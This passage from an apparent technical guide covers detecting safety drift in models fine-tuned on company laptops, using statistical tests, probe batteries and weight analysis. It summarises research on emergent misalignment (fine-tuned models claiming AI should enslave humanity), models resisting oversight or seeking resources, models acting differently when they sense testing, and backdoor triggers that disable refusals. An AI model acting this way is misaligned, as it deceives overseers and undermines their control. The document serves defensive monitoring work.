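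The result comes from the company that developed the method, and it is for replacing a whole model, not fine-tuning one. API-TAIL could well miss an adapter that makes every answer slightly different, because adjusting the temperature may offset part of that difference. It did worst on the closest relative of the claimed model, the previous release served from the developer's own platform, which it detected at most 7% of the time on long answers. The zero scores for the other tests are an extreme case of the loss of sensitivity that Karvonen and colleagues saw when they pooled configurations.

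### Fine-tuned models differ by design

Most of these methods test the hypothesis that two models are equal. The company already knows this is false for a laptop that fine-tunes its model every week, because the first training step changes the model. With a sensitive enough test, all 2,000 laptops would fail every Monday. If one passed, it would probably be because the test used too few answers.

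A p-value also combines the size of a change with the amount of evidence for it. Suppose the untouched copy refuses 18 of 20 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on one laptop refuses 14 of 20. Refusals fell by 20 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.24, which most people would read as no clear difference. Now suppose the untouched copy uses "however" in 50% of 20,000 sentences and the fine-tuned model on a second laptop uses it in 52% of another 20,000. The p-value is below 0.0001. A company that sorted its laptops by p-value would wrongly investigate the one with the small change in word use before the one with the large drop in refusals.

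A better report would give the size of the change with an interval around it. Gao and colleagues suggest interpreting an MMD by comparing it with distances between known models. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the reference weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. On the laptops, the company could compare the MMD with the distance between the untouched copy and the server's model, and with the distance between two adapters trained on the same documents with different seeds.

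A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers, though. In a set of coding tasks, the MMD between two services explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had a large MMD even though both services failed nearly every task, because they failed in different ways.

The tester can also narrow what the statistic measures. If the kernel depends only on whether an answer is a refusal, the MMD becomes the squared difference between the refusal rates. For rates of 90% and 70%, that is 0.20² = 0.04, and a change of style no longer affects it. However, the company must again judge each answer, and must decide beforehand which behaviour to look for.

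### Tolerance margins

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) test whether two models differ by more than a tolerance ε, rather than whether they differ at all. Their example is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after its safety tests and wants to be alerted only to drastic changes, which is close to the situation of the laptops. A scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example on toxicity, and the test compares the distributions of the two models' scores.

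The test resembles a series of bets against the claim that the change is within the tolerance. The tester starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network φ, which has learned from the earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart, bets on the scores b (from the baseline) and b′ (from the current model), and the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

If the change is within the tolerance, the tester cannot expect to gain from any sequence of bets, and the probability that the tester's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test therefore reports a change when the wealth reaches 20.

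This simplified example uses invented numbers and a fixed bet instead of the neural network. Let φ be 0.25 for a refusal and −0.25 for any other answer. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if only the untouched copy refuses, by 0.5 if only the fine-tuned model refuses, and by 1 otherwise, then divided by exp(ε). Setting ε to 0.02 tolerates a difference of 4 percentage points in refusal rates. If the untouched copy's true refusal rate is 90%, the fine-tuned model's is 70%, and their answers are independent, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 73 prompts. If the company tolerates 10 points instead, the same drop takes about 270 prompts to confirm, because it exceeds the tolerance by less.

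The guarantee holds whenever the tester looks at the result, so a laptop can run a few prompts while it is charging, stop, and continue the next day. It must finish before the next weekly run, which changes the model. A 5% error rate is too high for 2,000 laptops, since up to 100 could raise false alarms. To limit that to about two, the tester has to wait until the wealth reaches 1,000, which takes about 170 prompts in the example with the 4-point tolerance.

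Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and kept ten checkpoints of each. With ε at zero and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama 3 8B checkpoints closest to the original. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. These models were deliberately corrupted, so weekly changes to a model on a laptop could take more prompts to detect.

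The company chooses the tolerance. It could base this on the written standard, which allows a refusal rate of 85% where the untouched copy's rate is 88%, or on the changes that harmless fine-tuning normally causes.

### Comparison with control fine-tunes

That second option uses the matched benign controls. The company computes the same statistic for each control against the untouched copy, then checks whether the laptop's model differs from that copy more than the controls do. Richter and colleagues made this kind of measurement by comparing Llama 3 8B with five versions fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, one uncensored version, and the original under different sampling settings. The average toxicity and two measures of distance between the distributions shifted in line with each other.

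Suppose the MMDs of the 25 controls suggested earlier range from 0.01 to 0.04. A laptop at 0.03 is ordinary, and one at 0.09 is worth examining. Unlike a test of equality, this comparison allows for the wanted effects of fine-tuning, but 25 controls are too few for an automatic alarm. A laptop whose model was just like the controls would still have a 1 in 26 chance of having a higher MMD than all of them, so 2,000 such laptops would produce about 77 alarms a week. The comparison is more useful for deciding which laptops to examine first.

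It also doesn't show how the outputs have changed. A patent lawyer's model and a phishing writer's model may both end up at 0.09, and the company can tell them apart only by looking at how each model behaves. A laptop's model could lose most of its refusals and stay at 0.02, because harmful requests make up a small part of the test prompts, or none at all if the company uses Wikipedia passages.

### When any change is a fault

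Plain change detection is the right tool when nobody was supposed to fine-tune the model. For example, the company might exclude the reception computers from the weekly runs, or install a fixed model on a site server that controls machinery. Models on those devices should match the untouched copy, so any deviation is a reason to investigate. The same is true of an ordinary laptop between weekly runs, when its adapter should stay as it was on Monday.

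Comparing the model file's fingerprint with the approved one is simpler and detects any change to the file. But it can't show whether the runtime loaded that file, applied the right chat template or used the right settings. A log-probability check covers more of these steps. The company could store the log probabilities that each type of laptop produces for 20 short prompts, and each device could compare its own values with them by generating 20 tokens. The prompts should pass through the normal template and system prompt, because a test that bypasses them would miss a fault there. Penalties for repeated words may act only after the model has computed its probabilities, so it would be sensible to check a few complete answers at temperature 0 as well.

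The same check is also useful on the laptops that do fine-tune. If the log probabilities after a weekly run are identical to those before it, the run has probably failed, or the runtime hasn't loaded the new adapter. Without this check, the user may believe for weeks that the model is learning from their documents, and the company may keep testing an adapter that nobody is using.

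## How can test prompts show whether the change is harmful?

The patent lawyer's model and the phishing writer's model were equally far from the untouched copy, so the company has to tell them apart by asking each model questions for which it already knows what a harmful answer looks like. A probe battery is a fixed set of such questions about one kind of behaviour.

### From a question to a score

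Kaplan's self-interest battery, for example, measures whether a model turns down options that would give it more resources, access or independence than its task needs. It has 30 core questions, which he calls stems, each worded in six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. For every stem, Kaplan lists the possible kinds of answer: the model can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge. Only declining counts as "aligned", his word for the wanted answer.

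Each question stem was checked against written criteria before use. No reasonable reviewer should dispute which answer is wanted. If the wanted answer depends on who is in charge, the setting has to establish who that is, since a user can claim any authority. A chat question has to ask what the model would do, because the model can't send an email or copy a file in a plain chat.

A second battery of the same size tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. The third is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without rewordings. Another language model, the classifier, assigns each reply to one of the listed categories. A model's score is the share of its replies that are aligned, and drift is the difference between two models' scores in percentage points.

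Both models answer the same prompts, so the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the untouched copy and a laptop's fine-tuned model each answer 200 harmful requests (the numbers are invented):

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy refuses | 168 | 12 |
| Untouched copy complies | 2 | 18 |

The refusal rates are 90% and 85%. The models behaved the same way on 186 of the requests, which therefore don't show which model refuses more. Of the 14 on which they differed, 12 went in the harmful direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.3% of the time. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is weaker evidence of a change, because it ignores the fact that both models received the same requests.

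A model that hedges on one wording of a question will probably hedge on the other five, so the six answers provide less information than six independent ones. Kaplan therefore calculates his intervals by resampling whole stems rather than individual answers. In his data, the similarity between rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 180 answers could provide as little information as 60 independent ones.

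### Emergent misalignment

A lawyer's model is worth testing on more than law, and a programmer's on more than code. The best-known reason is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Kaplan and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) both summarise. Betley's team fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. This spread from a narrow task to unrelated behaviour is called emergent misalignment. It was most pronounced in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

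*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and found that wrong advice has the same effect in subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for models fine-tuned on the laptops, because an employee is less likely to notice a subtle error in an old document.

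Smaller models misbehave at very different rates. Kaplan cites a test of nine open models in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Nghiem and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 examples per run. One run on insecure code produced 4.0% misaligned answers, and one on subtly wrong professional advice produced 29.2%. They had GPT-4o rate how aligned each answer was, counted scores below 30 as misaligned, and left out refusals and incoherent replies, so their rates can't be compared directly with refusal rates.

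In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose bad data. An employee's files won't contain thousands of wrong answers, though they might include outdated safety instructions, pushy sales scripts or code with known vulnerabilities. Kaplan's main experiment comes closest to showing whether a small share of such material is enough to have the same effect.

### Known doses of harmful advice

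Kaplan's study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, used two open models. Qwen3.5-9B has a phase in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, which an operator can switch off, while Llama 3.1 8B has no such phase. Kaplan fine-tuned LoRA adapters for both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same at every dose, and measured drift against the model trained only on correct answers.

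Scores on test prompts can vary even when a model has not drifted. To measure that variation before looking for drift, the researcher had every model answer every prompt twice with random sampling. Across 40 models and settings, scores on the self-interest prompts typically differed by about 3 points between the two runs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

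The table gives the change in self-interest scores, in percentage points, and the share of new medical questions to which Qwen gave harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's harmful advice, reasoning on | Qwen's harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 0% | 25% |
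| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

In the third row, three-quarters of Qwen's training answers were harmful. Its result changed by about 1 point when it reasoned first and by 30 points when it didn't, although the weights were identical. A tester who used only the default setting, in which Qwen reasons first, would have passed it.

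The change also occurred outside medicine. Llama's self-interest score was 41 points lower after training on risky financial advice than after training on prudent advice. The change also seems to require training. When Kaplan instead put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation, the unmodified Qwen's self-interest score, with reasoning on, was within 1 point of its score with 100 correct exchanges. Qwen gave no harmful advice in the 194 medical questions it answered, but it left more questions unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

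When 25% of the training data was harmful, the drift with reasoning off was still within the noise. If a few bad files in a laptop's weekly run have a proportionately small effect, a test battery of this size would probably miss it. This is a guess based on two models and mostly one training run per dose of harmful data. Unlike in Kaplan's setup, the 2,000 laptops may also train on the same bad folder every week.

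### A single score can hide the change

Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, including whether a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure and whether it invents references. In that run, the overall score of the fully harmful model fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Anyone who reported only that score would have found no drift, even though the model's score had fallen by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight acceptance. The oversight result was only borderline.

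An average can hide a large change in one behaviour. If seven behaviours have equal weight, an 18-point fall in one of them lowers the overall score by less than 3 points. Looking at each behaviour separately avoids this, but with seven comparisons, at least one is more likely to show a change by chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new stems for two of the behaviours and repeated the measurement. The fall in self-interest was then 12 points, which was smaller but still clear. The company could likewise treat the first alarming result as provisional and check it with questions that the laptop's model hasn't answered yet.

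### Why reasoning changes the result

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of Qwen's drift. In a further experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At the 75% dose, drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a stock sentence left about 15 points of drift, but these comparisons were exploratory and fairly noisy.

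One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning before answering allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Kaplan found little sign that the model reached a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then concealed it. At the 75% dose, only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

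Reasoning doesn't always make answers safer, though. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3 without further fine-tuning. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The smallest increase, from 18.3% to 20.0%, was in the 8-billion-parameter model, which ran in 4-bit form like the laptops' copies. Latif and colleagues tested only harmful requests and used an older generation of Qwen, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that nobody can predict whether a model will look less safe with reasoning on or off.

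If the company's model can reason, the company should run the test prompts with reasoning on and off, and compare each result with the untouched copy in the same setting. This matters especially on laptops, where an employee or an update may shorten the reasoning to save time or power. The company should also score the reasoning. Latif and colleagues point out that a refusal can follow reasoning that already contains the harmful help, and with open models the user can normally read it.

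The company should also count unanswered questions. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, but the model trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the prompts. In the main experiments he discarded those attempts and asked again. He thinks this hid some of the drift, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it.

### How many questions are enough?

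The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would find with a stated probability, here 80%, when it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. For two models that refuse with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose answers are all independent, the number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To distinguish a refusal rate of 90% from one of 85%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 answers per model. Rare behaviour takes many more answers to measure. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and many published rates are that low. He adds that the original evaluation of emergent misalignment used only eight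 questions, so repeating them thousands of times reveals little about how a model would respond to other questions.

His own batteries could detect the following changes, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
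| Llama, correct advice against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across all the listed comparisons, the range is about 3 to 11 points for self-interest and 11 to 23 for harmful requests. With 35 harmful requests, a model's refusals could fall by a tenth and the drop would look like noise.

Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many question stems (120 instead of 30), because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of stems. Adding new wordings of the same stem helps much less than adding new stems.

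Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, especially when fine-tuning has left most answers unchanged. In the 200-request example, the models' labels differed on 7% of the prompts. At that rate, about 210 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point drop. If the labels differed on 15%, it would take about 460.

To keep 2,000 laptops to about two false alarms per round of tests, the company has to raise its threshold from 2 standard errors to about 3.3. It then needs about 1,500 independent answers instead of 680 for the same sensitivity. Alternatively, it could test in two stages. A short battery with a 5% threshold would wrongly flag about 100 laptops, and a second battery with new questions and a 2% threshold would wrongly flag about two of those. However, a model that has drifted is detected only if it fails both tests, so the second battery should be large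 enough that it seldom misses a drifted model.

The null test also has to cover fine-tuned models. When Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times with random sampling, the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A company that measured noise only on its untouched copy would therefore underestimate the noise in a fine-tuned model's scores.

### Benchmarks that disagree

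Most companies will start with public safety benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test prompts. These often give conflicting results for the same fine-tuned model. Seth and colleagues' medically trained Llama 3.1 8B had the refusal rates given earlier, 79.5% on HarmBench but only 22.1% on AdvBench. For their smaller clinical assistant, built on Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench gave the worse result, with refusals falling from 87.0% to 57.5%, compared with a fall from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench. The company can't simply pick the stricter benchmark, because which one is stricter depends on the model and its training.

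In other studies, scores on different benchmarks change in the same direction but by different amounts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models, on harmless instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% overall. It rose on all four benchmarks, but by 13.0 percentage points on AdvBench and only 3.2 on HarmBench.

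Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can look safer or less safe than the original depending on the test prompts. Their maths-trained Llama 3.1 8B looked safer on SORRY-Bench and less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, with the same judge scoring both. The result can also depend on the measure. In their 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of harmful answers often fell during training while the share of requests the model complied with rose. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models.

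A general benchmark can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. After fine-tuning, the credit-risk assistant in the study by Seth and colleagues did only slightly worse on general harmful requests. But on prompts about fair lending, it cited characteristics such as sex or religion to justify its decisions in 96% of answers, up from 67%.

The company will therefore need some batteries of test prompts of its own. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes building two for fields where standard ones were scarce. The researchers had a large model generate 2,000 candidate prompts each for law and finance, then filtered and labelled them by hand, which left 201 for law and 142 for finance. A company could do this once for each department. With around 200 prompts, each battery would detect a drop of about 5 points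 in a paired comparison if few answers change between the two models, and a drop of 9 or 10 points if their answers are effectively independent.

### Lost skills

Fine-tuning can also harm a model by making it worse at ordinary work. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on a narrow subject overwrites abilities the model had before. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) argues that nobody can predict the amount of forgetting from the training method alone. It measures forgetting by giving the model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, before and after fine-tuning.

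The losses can be small. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a version of LoRA that keeps the original weights in low precision, much as the laptops do, to train Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra.

| Test | Questions | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | about 239 fewer |
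| GSM8K (maths) | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 3 fewer |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 1 fewer |

The researchers conclude that their method prevents forgetting. The MMLU loss is too large to be chance, though it may not matter in practice. The other two tests are too small to show much either way, because another random seed could easily have changed the results on three maths problems.

Average knowledge scores may also miss the skills people notice. According to *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on all six safety-related measures, which included keeping priorities straight, handling contradictions and treating demographic groups alike. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter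 in real use and largely ignore how a model behaves in interactions. For the laptops, it would be useful to supplement any exam with a few dozen routine tasks, such as following a length limit, asking when a request is unclear, and admitting that a document doesn't contain the answer.

### Errors by the judge

Another language model usually labels these replies. Kaplan checked his classifier against blind labels for 60 replies. It agreed on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, and on 71 of 72 harmful requests in a separate set. However, an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies and Kaplan labelled only 20 of them himself, so the human checking was limited.

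Agreement figures also depend on how common each label is. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), an AI judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of safety labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Together, the two figures imply that a judge guessing at random, but using each label as often as the AI judge did, would have agreed with clinicians about 59% of the time.

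Kaplan argues that drift detection doesn't need a perfect judge, because the same errors affect both models and cancel. This is only partly true. Suppose the judge labels a share s of harmful answers as harmful, and wrongly labels a share f of harmless answers that way. If the true rate of harmful answers rises from p₀ to p₁, the measured rise is

(s − f) × (p₁ − p₀)

If a classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless answers before and after fine-tuning, those errors don't create a false increase in harm, as Kaplan says, but the measured change is still smaller than the real one. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. At those rates, a real rise of 20 percentage points in harmful answers would be measured as about 15.

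Fine-tuning causes a worse problem when it changes the judge's error rate, as it did with the single-letter answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. If f rises from 2% to 20% while the true rate stays at 5%, the measured rate rises by 17 points even though the model is no more harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the fluency of replies as well as their safety, so that testers can spot such cases.

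A milder version of this problem affected Kaplan's results. Some replies were based on a misreading of the question, such as treating it as advice about the user's own situation, but the classifier categorised them anyway. These misreadings affected between a quarter and a third of the paired Llama replies. Excluding the affected replies reduced the drift at the 75% dose only from 18.6 to 16.7 points, but a 6-point effect of financial advice on Qwen was no longer distinguishable from zero.

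A better judge would have made the measurements only slightly more precise. The classifier used as the judge contributed 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from random variation in the models' answers. The company would do better to spend its money on more questions and have staff read a sample of replies from each department. It should also keep the replies so that it can rescore them if it finds a fault in the judge.

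### Prompts that are too easy or look like tests

A battery of test prompts may reveal little about a change in a model's inclinations if the untouched copy already gives the wanted answer almost every time. With reasoning on, 97% of the replies from Kaplan's correct-advice Qwen received the top mark on a seven-point scale, so the scale could show almost no improvement and few fine distinctions.

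A fall in refusals is harder to detect on prompts that the original model almost always refuses. Suppose fine-tuning divides the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 on every prompt. If the original model refused with probability 0.98, the new probability is 0.95, and detecting the fall takes about 510 independent answers per model. If it refused with probability 0.50, the new probability is 0.27, and about 65 answers per model are enough. The company should therefore include borderline requests, which the original model sometimes refuses, because they give the earliest warning. But a change on those requests may be harmless, so the company also needs to include plainly dangerous requests that the model should always refuse.

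Another weakness is that the prompts look like tests. Models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, and Kaplan cites an experiment in which researchers trained one to behave differently when it noticed. Two AI judges rated how test-like his prompts seemed, giving them an average of 6 on a seven-point scale. But answers to the stems that looked most like tests didn't drift any more or less than answers to the others. Qwen showed no drift in the setting where it most often mentioned being tested, which it did in its reasoning on 75% of prompts.

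This is reassuring about accidental drift, the main concern on the laptops. Kaplan notes that it doesn't cover a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. He also cites a more ordinary version of the problem, in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look fine in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks with tools. If employees use the local model to edit files or run commands, the test batteries should include such tasks.

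The format of a test prompt can affect the result even in a simple chat. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, and they cite evidence that turning an open request into a forced choice between options can get around a model's refusals. If a laptop model is fine-tuned to fill in forms, some of the harmful test requests should be written as forms.

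### What a laptop can afford to run

Kaplan's three batteries contain 395 prompts, and each model answered them twice. At 200 tokens per answer, that is 158,000 tokens, which would take about 51 minutes at the same 52 tokens per second as before. With reasoning, the test would take 34 hours if each reply used the full 8,000 tokens that Kaplan allowed. Limiting reasoning to 256 tokens would reduce this to about two hours, so the test could run overnight while the device charges, but the results would only show how the model behaves with that limit.

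The company can store the untouched copy's replies until the next update instead of generating them again each week, because they stay the same at temperature 0 with the runtime fixed. For the most serious requests, it would be worth sampling ten answers from each model at a temperature above 0, since a single reply at temperature 0 can hide a weakened refusal.

Refusal tests can be shorter still. A model's opening words usually show whether it will help, so the runtime could stop after 40 tokens. Running 1,500 requests would then take about 19 minutes, compared with 96 minutes at 200 tokens. These short outputs are only good enough for counting refusals, because someone needs to see the whole answer to judge whether it is harmful. Even the count may miss some refusals, since some models comply for a sentence before they decline.

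Scoring the replies is harder to do on the device than generating them. Kaplan's classifier has 70 billion parameters, so the replies would normally go to the company's server, and as mentioned earlier, they may repeat passages from the user's documents. The laptop could instead turn off the adapter and use the original model as the judge, which needs no second model. None of these studies tested this, and an 8-billion-parameter judge would probably make more mistakes, so the company would first have to check its scores against human labels. The company must also keep the test prompts out of the folders used for weekly training.

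A sensible schedule might be a 15-minute test after each weekly run, covering refusals and a few routine tasks, with prompts drawn afresh from a large pool each time. The full set could run monthly, or whenever the short test suggests a problem. Broad knowledge tests suit the server better. A 500-question MMLU test on a laptop could reliably detect a loss of about 8 points without pairing, and perhaps 3 or 4 with it, so it could easily miss a loss as small as the one in the FORM study. The company could instead run the full MMLU test on its matched benign controls to learn how much its training recipe generally lowers scores.

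### When a battery finds no drift

A result of "no drift found" can mean that the model hardly changed or that the test was too small to tell. Reporting how large a change could still be there helps readers distinguish the two. For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval.

| Self-interest comparison | Measured change | 90% interval | Largest change not ruled out |
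|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against correct advice | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 points |
| Llama, correct advice against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 points |

Only the first row supports a claim that behaviour stayed nearly the same, and only with reasoning on. Even that bound is a little optimistic, because Kaplan ran the models in that comparison on different servers, which can add differences of up to about 3 points. In the other two rows, he detected no change. In the second, the true change could well be large, given how much the same model's behaviour changed at higher doses.

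The bound applies only to the behaviour and settings that were tested. The model in the first row is the one whose score fell by 30 points when its reasoning was turned off. If a laptop's model passes a battery of tests on harmful requests, that result is no evidence about its legal advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may affect safety differently in other languages, so a pass in English is weak evidence of safety in French.

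For the weekly decision, the company could require evidence that a model is acceptable, rather than accept it until there is evidence of harm. Suppose the company tolerates a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the refusal rate. If a model's measured change is −2 points, with a 90% interval from −6 to +2, it would pass an ordinary test for drift because the interval includes zero. It would not yet pass the stricter test, because a 6-point drop is still possible, so the laptop should run more prompts. If the true refusal rate is still 90%, about 450 independent answers per model give an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop. Until the new model passes, the laptop could keep using last week's adapter, provided that one passed.

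## What do weights and internal activations reveal about drift?

Test prompts cover only the behaviours their author thought of, and an overnight run on a laptop yields only a few hundred answers. The company can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning changes both whatever the prompt, so they can reveal a change that no test prompt touches, although working out whether the change matters is much harder than detecting it.

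### Measuring the change in the weights

Comparing file fingerprints shows only whether a file has changed, and after a weekly run it always has. The next step is to measure by how much. For one weight matrix, let ΔW be the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ²)

If a laptop stores its adapter separately, the adapter already gives the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, ΔW = (α/r)BA. Software can compute the norm of ΔW from the two thin matrices, B and A, without building the full matrix. The norm of either thin matrix alone is a poor measure of the change, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model exactly as it was.

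Merging makes this comparison much less useful. Suppose the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a norm of 1 (an invented figure), so a typical entry of ΔW is about 0.00024, and the rounding step is 0.01, as in the earlier example. If the software adds the update to weights that are already rounded, a weight has to move by 0.005 to reach the next code. Rounding again with the same scales therefore returns nearly every weight to its old code and erases the fine-tuning. If the software instead adds the update to the 16-bit original and then rounds, about 2% of the weights move by a full step. The difference between the two 4-bit files then has a norm of about 5.7, most of which comes from rounding.

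### Why size is a poor guide to effect

A weight matrix multiplies the activations, which are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. An update ΔW to the matrix therefore changes the layer's output by ΔW × a, where a is the activation that reaches the layer. Suppose activations have two numbers and typically look like (10, 0.1). An update with a norm of 1 that acts only on the first number shifts the output by 10, while an update with the same norm that acts only on the second shifts it by 0.1. Even the larger shift may be harmless, depending on whether its effect on later layers changes the model's greetings or its refusals.

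Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful and harmless data, saved a checkpoint every ten training steps, and tried to identify the dangerous checkpoints from various measurements. An alarm based on the adapter's total norm missed 50.2% of them and wrongly flagged 16.7% of the safe ones. Using a separate norm for each layer reduced these rates to 17.1% and 10.8%, so it helps to know where in the model the change occurred. An alarm based on the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints.

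For the laptops, the norm is useful mainly as a check on the weekly run. A norm of zero means nothing was trained, and a norm fifty times higher than usual probably means something went wrong.

### Directions in the update

An update has directions as well as a size. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits any matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece measures how far an incoming activation points along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the strength σᵢ, and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the output. The pieces with the largest σᵢ are the strongest changes that fine-tuning made.

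In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to find inputs that trigger something the model learned in fine-tuning. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) They flag any input that falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

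Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, in which a secret phrase switches off the refusals. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the phrase and wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the conversations with the phrase. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations, and the method did much better when the test was repeated with other trigger words. Results varied more for models trained to forget a subject, where the method flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject.

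If n inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1 in n chance of being the highest so far in a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A rank-8 adapter has no more than 8 directions per matrix, or at most 512 across two matrices in each of 32 layers. To guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1%, a laptop would need about 100,000 inputs. That bound is pessimistic, because an input that is extreme in one direction is often extreme in others. But the laptop in the example handles only 75 requests a week, and each new adapter has new directions, so the count would start again every Monday.

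Zhong and Raghunathan's method also doesn't match the example's adapter, which changes only the query and value matrices. The method uses the attention output matrix and the last matrix of each layer's feed-forward block, and ΔW would be zero for both on these laptops. The company would have to train those matrices as well or adapt the method.

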